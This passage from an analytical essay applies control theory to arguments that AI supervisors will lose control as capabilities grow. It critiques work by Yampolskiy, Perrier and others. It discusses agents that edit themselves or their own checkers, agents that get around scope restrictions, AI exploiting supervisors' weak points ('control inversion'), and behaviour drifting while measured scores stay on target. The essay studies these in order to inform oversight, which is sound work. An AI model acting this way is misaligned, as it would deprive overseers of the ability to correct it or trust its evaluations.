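A small calculation shows how tests could miss this. Suppose the agent's behaviour drifts by 0.1 between checks, and a correction of size u, which cannot exceed 1, moves it back by b·u. If b starts at 1 and falls by 10 per cent between checks, supervisors can cancel the drift at the first 22 checks, but at the 23rd even the largest correction is too small. Until then the agent's corrected behaviour stays the same, so supervisors would need to track the size of the correction, which has doubled by the eighth check, to see the problem coming. Wang and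 colleagues propose a similar measurement, in which testers probe b, in the dual-control sense, by applying a fixed batch of corrections and recording how much the system changes.

Wang and colleagues' experimental evidence is weak. They trained a small classifier on artificial data and compared a version that stopped early with one that trained 2.4 times as far. Both were about 92 per cent accurate. The same corrective training then improved the early version's score by 0.0050 and the later version's by 0.0044, but the reported spread of each figure is more than five times the difference between them. The experiment tests overtraining rather than self-modification, because neither version edited itself. Wang and colleagues call it a toy study. They accept that present methods of control are necessary and argue only that they are not enough.

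### The argument as a chain of premises

None of these writers states the argument in terms of plants, models and dwell times. The following reconstruction tries to give it the strongest form that the theory in the earlier sections allows, and none of them has endorsed it:

1. Control needs a valid model of the plant.
2. Capability gains invalidate the model.
3. Nobody can fit a new model before the next gain arrives.
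4. So supervisors eventually lose control.

Whether the conclusion is alarming depends on what "control" means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set and achieve goals, and notes that nobody can be absolutely certain of doing so. If control required that certainty, nobody would ever have had control, and capability gains would make no difference. The European code of practice, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, gives a more useful definition, in which people lose control when they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

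### Control without an accurate model

Premise 1 usually rests on the good regulator theorem. As Yampolskiy quotes it, the theorem covers only regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, so it does not apply to a controller that is merely good enough. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares the theorem with the internal model principle, which control engineers use more and which the paper describes as precise and falsifiable within its scope. The principle is that a controller must contain a model of whatever generates a disturbance if it is to cancel that type of disturbance completely and keep doing so when the plant's parameters change a little. For a constant disturbance, a running total of past errors is enough. A car's cruise control can use such a total to hold its speed on a steady slope without a figure for the car's mass.

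Yampolskiy also borrows Ashby's point that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, since perfect regulation would leave no errors to respond to. Such a regulator can still control well. Cruise control needs an error to detect that a slope has begun, but the running total then preserves the adjustment and can keep the error at zero until the slope changes.

The simplest adaptive controller in the earlier sections stabilizes its plant without ever learning the plant's growth rate, and Mårtensson's search needs hardly any knowledge of the plant's structure. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, likewise holds that systematically probing a system's inputs and outputs can provide enough understanding to control it.

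Premise 1 is therefore false as stated, but a weaker version holds. Even Mårtensson's search works only if the plant stays linear and keeps its inputs and outputs. The search also causes large transients, and a single one that large in an AI system might be a catastrophe. So control without an accurate model still depends on some facts about the plant staying true, such as that a shutdown command works or that the system can act only through channels that supervisors monitor. The argument then needs a stronger premise 2, because the capability gain has to make those facts false, not just make some predictions wrong.

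### Gains that leave the model usable

Many capability gains do not make a system uncontrollable. In Duan's study, a linear map was enough to repair most of the probes that fine-tuning had made outdated. A few test scores were also enough to place new models in a pattern fitted to older ones. Some gains make control easier, as the aircraft's new brake did when the pilot could command it. An AI system can likewise become easier to control when it gets better at following instructions.

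Ashby's law seems to support premise 2, because a system that can do more things gives its supervisor more variety to handle. This reasoning assumes that different actions always lead to different outcomes under the same response, which is often false. When it is true, a supervisor with 10 possible responses to an AI system's 1,000 kinds of action cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 100, and doubling the kinds of action doubles that minimum. The assumption fails when the supervisor blocks actions, because every blocked action has the same result, that nothing happens. One response can therefore deal with unlimited variety, and a supervisor who blocks everything except a short list of approved actions does not need to understand the rest.

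*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) argues that the difficulty of deploying a system safely depends on the scope of its work, which is a product decision, and not on how capable the model is. On this view, a model that sorts invoices does not become harder to supervise when it learns chemistry.

This is too optimistic if the gain helps the system get around the limits on its scope, as when Claude got around restrictions on real websites in 2026. Short lists of approved actions also protect less when the job is open-ended. An agent allowed to write and run code can do almost anything through that one action. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for broad agents that gain new tools or learn to get around their restrictions, and least plausible for narrow systems whose restrictions still work.

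### The interval between gains

If a gain does invalidate the model, supervisors need time to fit a new one. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* states that a regulator that cannot acquire and send corrective signals fast enough will fail, however good its control law and however strong its actions. But premise 3 also assumes that supervisors cannot influence when the next gain arrives.

Developers control the timing of many capability gains, because they decide when to train a model, when to release it and which tools to connect. Suppose that testing takes 30 days and a new version is ready every 60. If the developer releases each version immediately and tests it afterwards, the supervisors' model of the system is out of date half the time. If the developer keeps the old version in service until testing is finished, users never deal with an untested version, and the developer gives up a month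 of revenue or prestige instead of control. Anthropic made a similar choice when it froze changes to its training tasks for a month.

A company that waits 30 days while its rivals don't will fall behind, which may reduce its influence over how others build AI. Competition therefore discourages waiting but doesn't make it impossible, and agreements, laws or a shared fear of accidents could change the incentives. A version can also do harm before its release, because developers use new models internally and tests sometimes affect real computer systems.

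Gains might also come at shorter and shorter intervals as AI does more of the research. Suppose that the first interval lasts 120 days, each later one is 10 per cent shorter, and a test takes 30 days. The fifteenth interval, which begins after about two and a half years, is the first that is shorter than the test. If each gain also shortens the test by 5 per cent, this first happens at the twenty-seventh interval. If each gain shortens the test by 10 per cent, it never happens. Premise 3 is therefore a forecast about how quickly gains and testing will each speed up, and control theory does not determine which will speed up faster.

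Self-modification is a more serious problem, because an agent that edits itself can change between releases. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theory of computation to show that no general procedure can verify every modification that an agent might propose. The difficulty comes from programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions, and it can be avoided by restricting the agent to a finite set of proposals and a bounded evaluation. A checker can also reject whatever it fails to verify in time, as software engineers often do, although this means rejecting some harmless improvements. Wang and colleagues add that the agent must not be able to modify the checker, since it could then approve any change.

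Yampolskiy accepts that developers could in theory design a system that is easy to verify, but doubts that they will. He estimates at most about a 9 per cent chance that safety-minded researchers will build the first general AI. He gets this figure by comparing about 100 people at a safety workshop with more than 10,000 at the main conference, and counting each safety researcher as ten times as productive. The estimate treats everyone at the conference as competing to build the same system. A few companies build the strongest models, so their policies matter much more than conference attendance.

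Changes made by users are the hardest part of premise 3 to answer. Users write new scaffolds, connect tools and raise budgets without asking the developer. The developer can monitor these changes and withdraw access when a model runs on its own computers, but not when people run downloaded copies of the weights. Yampolskiy reproduces an argument that somebody could remove the safeguards from a safe AI program and distribute copies that nobody could recall. Nobody controls the interval between capability gains in such copies. It follows that somebody will probably fail to control some systems, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can control any system.

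### From an outdated model to lost control

Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would not follow immediately. Supervisors with an outdated model have lost their guarantees, but they may still be able to direct the system or shut it down. Most of the impossibility theorems in the earlier sections are worst-case results about a class of plants, so they do not show whether a particular AI system would escape control.

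This objection is weaker for AI than for aircraft. An AI system with goals opposed to its supervisors' might choose the actions they handle worst, whereas gusts of wind are not chosen to exploit an autopilot's weaknesses. Yampolskiy compares AI safety with cryptography and adversarial games, which require planning for the worst case. Barrett and colleagues cite an extreme possibility that Aguirre calls control inversion, in which the AI comes to control its human controllers. Worst-case theorems therefore become more relevant if the system is both capable enough to find its supervisors' weak points and inclined to use them. Gaining capabilities may make a system able to do this without making it inclined to.

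A system can also be under control even when it is controlled poorly. A controller for an unknown plant that keeps varying may have a permanent loss of performance and still keep the plant bounded. A company whose AI agents always waste 5 per cent of their budget has a performance problem, but it can still switch them off. However, the bound may be too large to be useful. One of the plants in the section on unknown structure counts as stable although its output reaches a billion. For an AI system, the bound would have to exclude irreversible harm.

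The claim that control will eventually fail rests on accumulating risk. *Designing for perpetual control* argues that a machine that keeps modifying itself will sooner or later reach an unsafe state if only a tiny fraction of the available paths are safe. If every update has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding one is 37 per cent over 100 updates and below 1 per cent over 500.

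The total risk can stay low if the risk per update falls as supervisors learn. If the nth update has a failure chance of 1 per cent divided by n², the total risk stays below 1.7 per cent, however many updates follow. If the chance is 1 per cent divided by n, failure is certain in the long run, but the risk over the first 500 updates is only about 7 per cent. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the related point that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out a low total probability of failure over many rounds of self-modification. Conservation of energy rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine, but no comparable law stops the risk per update from falling, and nothing guarantees that it will fall fast enough.

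Supervisors can improve too, most obviously by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This may let monitoring keep pace with the systems it covers, but people then have to trust the supervising AI despite its blind spots. Yampolskiy cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that an AI that activates a more powerful AI might face its own control problem.

The argument also needs the premise that a period without a valid model is enough to lose control for good. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* describes one way this might happen. It treats loss of control as a shift to a second stable state, so restoring the earlier conditions is not enough to restore control. For example, if overworked reviewers resign, slowing releases to the old pace will not bring them back.

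Prominent experts also disagree about whether lost control can be regained. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree on forecasts and causes, including how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. These two questions correspond to premise 3 and the missing premise about recovery in the reconstruction. Control theory does not prove either premise, but it does identify what someone would have to measure.

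### The case for formal control theory

Perrier, whose toy model of training appeared earlier, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. In his view, researchers mostly report observations about particular models, and those observations are hard to generalize. He also thinks the field lacks a shared account of how safeguards at different levels affect one another.

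For the second gap he proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behaviour to government policy. Controls at each layer would guarantee some property, such as a limit on how far the outputs can move, so that the layer above could treat the one below as a well-modelled plant. This would help to expose conflicts between safeguards, such as a flawed supply of training data undermining a filter on the model's answers.

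Critics object that AI systems are too large and too nonlinear for these methods. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control were designed for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can provide useful bounds. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the bounds in the earlier sections all required a number, such as a limit on the noise, the growth rate or the modelling error, and Perrier gives none for a real language model.

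His toy model also makes the problem much easier than it is. It treats c, the list of each weight's effect on the measured behaviour, as known, and it lets the developer move every weight directly. The quantity the controller minimises includes the distance between the weights and a set of target weights, but a developer who knew the target weights could load them. The model also assumes that the controller has to estimate the weights from the behaviour. In practice, developers can read every weight exactly but don't know c.

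There is a mathematical difficulty as well. Perrier combines a feedback rule with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a plant's state from noisy outputs, and says that the combination is provably optimal. The filter's steady-state formula needs a matrix P, which describes the uncertainty about the weights, that satisfies

Σ = (P·c)(P·c)ᵀ / (cᵀ·P·c + σ²)

where Σ describes the noise in the weights and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The right-hand side allows noise in only one direction. With two or more weights and independent noise in each, no P satisfies the equation. A single output cannot reveal all the weights, so the uncertainty about the rest grows without limit.

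Suppose a system has two weights that each take random steps of size 0.1, and the output measures only the first. The controller can hold the first weight near its target indefinitely. After 10,000 steps, the second has typically drifted about 10 units from where it started, but the measured output does not show this. If the second weight affects something that nobody tests, the system drifts while its scores stay on target, much as expected from the snapshot argument. Measuring more outputs, or reading the weights directly, would fix this problem. Perrier's general case does not depend on this example, but the example gives it little support.

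A capability gain would add a new behaviour with its own unknown c, and the model cannot represent an added behaviour. Perrier lists adaptive control among the available tools but does not work out a case where the system gains capabilities. He calls for guarantees under well-defined assumptions about what an AI system can do, and a capability gain may violate those assumptions. He therefore also has to answer premise 2.

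Other work makes a better case for the approach. Eslami and Yu's dwell-time condition matched their simulations well, although they knew the plant's equations. *GenCtrl* (2026) instead treats a generative model as a black box and estimates, with statistical guarantees, which outputs a user can reach by choosing the inputs. In its experiments, controllability was fragile and depended on the model, the task and the starting prompt.

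The guarantees in *GenCtrl* hold only for the inputs, starting states and measure of output that the user specified. A supervisor could still use the method to check whether a new version responds to the same instructions as the old one did. Each new version or tool would need a fresh estimate, which adds to the time supervisors need between gains in capability.
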